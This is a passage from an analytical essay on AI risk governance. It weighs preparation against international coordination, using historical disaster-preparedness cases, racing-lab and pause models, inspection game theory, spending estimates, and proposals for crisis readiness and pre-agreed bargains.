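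Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for this. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when a president began and finished them within one term, so credit going to a successor does not fully explain the pattern. Voters also did not reward large projects more than small ones. Who received the money seemed to matter. Voters responded to payments made directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not to relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris. Most preparedness spending also benefits whole communities. Voters also cannot see the damage that a flood wall prevented, although Healy and Malhotra could not test how much this matters.

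Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that traced opposition to a lack of information about the advantages of preparedness over relief, rather than a lack of personal experience with disasters. If the study is right, telling voters that a dollar of prevention saves several dollars could increase support for preparedness spending.

Governments and companies probably spent too much on the Y2K problem, which seems to contradict this account. Quiggin attributes the overspending to reversed incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and heavy blame if a system failed, while one who recommended checking everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong at the new year. The danger had a fixed date, auditors demanded proof of readiness, and it would have been obvious whom to blame for a failure.

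Most preparation for advanced AI is more like flood prevention than Y2K. The danger has no fixed date, the benefits are spread across the population, and an official who funds preparation may leave office long before anyone needs it. Governments therefore have weak incentives to prepare, which supports the idea that the shortage of early efforts in Korzekwa's survey reflects how seldom people try. These weak incentives are also a problem for anyone who dismisses agreements because each party has too little incentive to take part. Rules that make somebody answerable for a failure, such as required audits or liability for harm, could bring AI closer to the Y2K case.

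### From ordinary disasters to existential risks

In the clearer successes, it helped that people understood how the harm would happen, could check their progress repeatedly, and knew who was supposed to do the work. The table compares these cases with pandemics and with loss of control over AI.

| Danger | Known mechanism | Repeated feedback | Clear responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Yes | Yes, from each new discovery | Yes, mainly NASA |
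| Y2K failures | Yes | Yes, from tests and early failures | Yes, each system's owner |
| Floods and storms | Yes | Yes, from frequent disasters | Partly, shared between levels of government |
| Pandemics | Partly, since each pathogen differs | Partly, from smaller outbreaks | Partly, shared by governments and the public |
| Loss of control over AI | Partly | From lesser failures only | Partly, mostly the developers |

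This pattern comes from a few cases, and the way they were chosen exaggerates the importance of feedback. Researchers can measure a preparation's results only where there is something to observe, so measured successes will mostly involve problems with plenty of feedback. Preparations without feedback might work just as well without anyone being able to tell.

Existential risks are the extreme case. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, cite an estimate that there was a 61% chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011, but they think people may never know the true chances. The fact that no such war happened is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If someone starts out thinking that 61% and 10% are equally plausible values for the risk, the chance of avoiding war was 39% on the first view and 90% on the second, so their confidence in the lower figure should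 rise only from 50% to 70%. It would be harder still to work out how much treaties, hotlines or protests reduced the risk.

Near misses can provide some of the missing feedback if people hear about them. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use nuclear weapons against what he took to be an attack, and another officer on board stopped him. Beard and Bronson note that the incident remained largely unknown until 2002, about 40 years later, which was too late to improve the safeguards of the time. Rules that require AI companies to report serious incidents within days are valuable partly for this reason.

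People can also measure progress towards preventing a disaster without waiting to see whether it happens. The asteroid search is the best model because it measured progress against a danger to the whole world. Astronomers could say they had found 95% of the large asteroids because they understood the danger well enough to estimate how many there were. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many ways people could lose control of an advanced AI system, so a developer that fixes 95% of the problems it knows about cannot tell how much of the danger remains.

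## Whether preparation can replace coordination

The sceptic's four premises do not quite show that societies should settle for preparation, because an agreement can be unlikely and still be worth pursuing. The conclusion also assumes that a society has to give up either preparation or coordination to get enough of the other. Some people think preparation can achieve what an agreement would, some think only an agreement can adequately protect against loss of control, and some think each response makes the other more effective.

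### Preparation as a substitute

Preparation can help even when it is incomplete. A hospital that patches half of its computers is safer than it was, while a treaty that only half of the necessary countries sign may protect nobody. A country can also start preparing without waiting for its rivals, and backup power or better software will be useful even if AI progress stalls.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) supports this view with a model. It uses the scenario from Gan's model of racing labs, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator then moves some of the customers' share to safety research. The regulator moves the most at the start, because early discoveries protect every later AI model.

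Every capability still arrives on its original date, so rivals gain no advantage over the lab. Customers lose about two months' worth of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well, for the same loss of service, lowers that chance by less than one more percentage point.

A 24-point fall is large for a policy that a government could impose without other countries' agreement, but the odds would still be about even. The model also includes only one lab, and competition could reduce the gain. In Gan's model of three racing labs, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs did not speed up. But safer development gives them less reason to hold back, so they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls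 only to 66%. With larger improvements in safety research, the labs' faster pace cancels up to about a third of the benefit.

### Coordination as the only adequate answer

People who think an agreement is necessary usually accept that preparation works against criminals and ordinary accidents. But if an AI system could defeat the response and prevent recovery, safety would depend on nobody building it before someone knew how to control it, which one careful developer cannot ensure.

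More safety work in every lab would not be enough in Gan's racing model. If each lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. With the same safety work and a common limit on capability research, it would be 4%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how long safety research might take. To keep the monthly risk from the scenario's most capable model below roughly 1%, researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. Even if a lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about three months, for a total of 17 months. A racing lab gets through the whole period in 18 months and gives safety only a twentieth of its computing power.

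These numbers support a long delay, but one country could achieve part of it alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a race in which the leading country is six months ahead of its rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need a year to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. When both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27%. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of the first year without an agreement. If it keeps pausing after that, its rival overtakes it. A joint pause can continue for longer, and one of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

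The low figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes, for example because its AI can protect the rest of the world. If each project stays dangerous until it is complete, a 24-month joint pause leaves the chance at 79%, because the rival, whose safety research is less productive, eventually finishes its own AI. The case for coordination is therefore strongest for delays longer than the leader's lead. But an agreement that postpones development might achieve very little unless it also improves the rival's safety work.

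### How each response can strengthen the other

An agreement provides time, which improves safety only if it is put to use. Amodei wants to use it for alignment research and testing, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of such research produces. Suppose a regulator allows development to be delayed by at most 12 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the risk below the ceiling within that limit.

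Waiting can also free computing power for safety. In the scenario, a lab's computing power quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to repeat the original capability research. In one version of this plan, the lab devotes the rest to safety, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers get nothing for two years. No company would choose that while its competitors were still selling, so the plan would need a rule that also binds competitors.

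Preparation can in turn help an agreement last. Gan treats cheating during a joint pause as a gamble, with invented payoffs. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, both countries return to the open race. With *q* as the chance of that happening, cheating does not pay when

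*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that *q* must be at least 32%.

Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter them, but they have to catch the others quickly. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project that starts later takes less time to catch up. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Faster detection takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to its members.

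If both sides commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement becomes more valuable and can last about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. The exact figures depend on the invented payoffs. People can work on safety research and cheaper inspection tools long before anyone signs a treaty. A society that neglected this work because it expected no agreement would make an agreement less likely to survive.

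### An illustration with invented numbers

A small example shows what a society would lose by giving up on an agreement. Let the risk of catastrophe be 30% without an agreement and 10% with one. An agreement has a 20% chance of happening, and preparation removes 20% of whatever risk remains. If *a* is the chance of an agreement and *m* is the share of risk that preparation removes, then

total risk = (1 − *m*) × (*a* × 10% + (1 − *a*) × 30%)

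With the starting values this is 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 20.8%.

If the society stopped seeking an agreement, the risk would rise to 24%. Giving up would make sense only if the effort saved improved preparation enough to remove at least about 31% of the risk, instead of 20%. So even a one-in-five chance of agreement is worth a fair amount of effort, provided that this effort doesn't take too much away from preparation.

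Extra effort could go toward making an agreement more likely or toward preparation. Making an agreement ten percentage points more likely lowers the total risk by 1.6 points, while ten more points of preparation lower it by 2.6. The table shows how this comparison changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Total risk | Effect of ten more points of chance for an agreement | Effect of ten more points of preparation |
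|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20.8% | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| Preparation removes 50% under an agreement, because there is more time | 20.2% | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| An agreement lowers the risk to 2% instead of 10% | 19.5% | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| An agreement lowers the risk to 2% and has a 60% chance | 10.6% | −2.2 | −1.3 |

Preparation looks better when an agreement is unlikely, because it helps in the many cases where negotiations fail. This advantage shrinks as the potential agreement becomes better and more likely, and it reverses in the last row.

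Raising the chance of an agreement by ten points may also be much harder or easier than raising preparation by ten points. With the starting values, effort should go to the agreement if the effort needed for ten points of preparation would instead raise the chance of an agreement by more than about 16 points. Nobody knows how much effort either would take.

A single figure for preparation also hides how much its effect varies between dangers. The risk in the starting case is 26% before preparation. If half of that came from a loss of control that no defence could stop, even perfect protection against everything else would leave the risk at 13%. Someone who believes this will put most of their effort into an agreement or into research on controlling AI, while someone who mainly fears cyberattacks can reasonably focus on preparation.

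### How much to spend

These percentages don't measure how much a society should be willing to pay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates this from the value people place on their own lives. American agencies treat preventing one death as worth about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

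In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction that will be settled at the end of a fixed period, ten years in the main case. If society spends *x*, the remaining risk is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Society should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

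The main case assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's national income would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If society also values one future generation, equal in size to the present one, the best annual spending rises to 29.5% of national income.

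Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the value of life, the length of the period and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But in 33% of them, the best choice was to spend nothing.

Those cases mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. If spending a year's national income would remove a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best level of spending in the main case drops from 15.8% to 7.2%. If it would remove only a tenth, the best level is zero. Jones had no measurements of effectiveness, so the simulations treat a wide range of values as equally likely. The 8.1% average therefore depends on that assumption as much as on the size of the risk.

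*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It finds that if nobody can halt AI development, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if that risk is near the low end of AI experts' estimates. But this figure assumes the risk would be eliminated completely, which no existing programme of research or preparation can guarantee.

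Jones's model is a good argument for accepting large costs to reduce AI risk, but it does not favour either preparation or agreement. It can look like support for preparation because it takes the development of AI as given, but the reasoning applies equally to any costly way of lowering the risk, including slower progress. Jones's own comparison is with COVID-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of national income, mostly by limiting economic activity.

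### Whether preparation weakens the will to agree

People tend to take more risks when something protects them from the consequences, which economists call *moral hazard*. If governments and companies feel prepared for dangerous AI, they may see less reason to slow it down.

The earlier example of two developers shows how this could happen. Both can stay careful when going fast carries a 30% risk of disaster. If preparation cuts that risk to 15%, below the 20% threshold, each does better by going fast whatever the other does. Developers that would have been careful now race, and they face a 15% chance of a disaster they would have avoided. But if they would have raced anyway, the same preparation halves their risk.

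The harm therefore depends on how good the prospects for an agreement were. Suppose that preparation improves by ten points but makes governments less willing to negotiate. In the illustration with a 20% chance of agreement, that chance would have to fall to about 1% to cancel the benefit. In the last row of the table, where an agreement is likely and very effective, a fall from 60% to 53% would be enough. Sceptics who consider an agreement nearly impossible have little reason to worry about moral hazard, and people who think one is close have more.

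In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when safety research improves, but this moral hazard cancels only part of the benefit of preparation. The result concerns companies choosing their speed, and there is little direct evidence about governments deciding whether to negotiate.

The effect probably also varies with the kind of preparation. A stockpile that makes leaders feel safe could reduce their interest in a treaty, but better chip monitoring makes a treaty easier to sign. Conversely, a government that expects an agreement soon may put off securing its power grid and be worse off if the talks fail.

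### Preparing for an agreement after a crisis

Preparation may also determine what kind of agreement becomes possible later. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) agree with sceptics that binding international limits on frontier AI are close to impossible under present conditions, because the United States and China both put national advantage first. But they expect that a serious AI crisis could make inaction so damaging that governments would suddenly be willing to act.

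Such openings do not last, because attention shifts and established interests regain influence. Governments therefore tend to use whatever institutions and plans they already have. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, countries could agree on new safety conventions partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency gave them a place to negotiate.

During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to intervene. Governments turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues also note that every major economy was suffering at once and that experts understood how the damage was spreading. Poorer countries had little influence on the new rules but had to live with them.

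The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a more mixed example. The program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. Britain had recently created a National Cyber Security Centre, which worked with private companies on the response. But some hospital organisations shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web domain. The attack exploited a known flaw, so better preparation could have prevented much of the damage.

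Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft treaties before a crisis, with agreed limits on unacceptable uses of AI, so that negotiators have something ready to sign. They also recommend giving public AI safety institutes legal authority to act in an emergency, building tools that can shut models down, and opening private channels between rival governments. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI incident, and that there is no standard way to report one across borders. The planned hotline between Washington and Beijing would fill only a small part of this gap.

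Much of this preparation is useful mainly for reaching an agreement. A government that abandoned coordination completely would have no reason to draft a treaty and nothing to offer when its rivals changed their minds.

The theory has weaknesses. Wilkinson and colleagues study three crises in detail and acknowledge that many others change nothing. A crisis can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. If an AI system disabled a country's power grid and its leaders suspected a foreign attack, they might speed up their own programme instead of negotiating. The financial crisis was unusually favourable to cooperation because countries shared the harm and the cause was fairly clear.

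The size of the crisis matters too. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade companies to call for a slower pace, but it did not produce binding limits on speed. A larger disaster might, but it would also do terrible harm. If the first major failure is an AI system that nobody can stop, there will be no later opportunity to coordinate. Preparing for such an opportunity is sensible, but waiting for one is risky because a disaster that societies can recover from may not come first.

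### Which problems can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine the argument that most preparation can be left to future AI. On this view, only making AI safe is urgent, because if superintelligence is hostile, other plans will not matter, and if it is on humanity's side, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could today.

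They agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, for example, searching for new drugs by today's methods matters mainly for the years before that happens. But they identify several situations in which waiting is a mistake:

- *The problem comes before the help.* A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power in a country. More capable AI would arrive too late, and the group would control it.
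- *Early decisions set lasting rules.* Countries are now developing norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major decisions about the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement on space has stood for nearly 60 years.
- *The work is slow for human reasons.* Negotiating a treaty, training officials and replacing leaders can take years, and better AI might not shorten them much.
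- *A bargain is possible only while nobody knows who will win.* The United States and China could each promise to share power and respect the other's sovereignty if it reaches superintelligence first. Afterwards the winner would have no reason to make that promise.

A bargain made in advance can benefit both sides because a guaranteed share may be worth more than a gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources with a 20% chance of all of it. The average amount is the same, but the first fifth would meet a country's most important needs. If a share's value grew with the square root of its size, the guarantee would be worth more than twice as much as the gamble. The main difficulty is making the winner keep its word, which is also a problem for promises to share the benefits of AI.

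People can also get help from AI sooner by collecting the data that a useful system will need, or by changing procurement rules that would stop officials from using it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting this help even a few months earlier could matter greatly when AI is advancing quickly, because it might arrive before the problem does.

Another option is to delay the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, so that people can first use advanced AI to work out fair rules. Leaving a problem to future AI is safe only if nobody acts before then, and when several countries could act, they need an agreement to wait.
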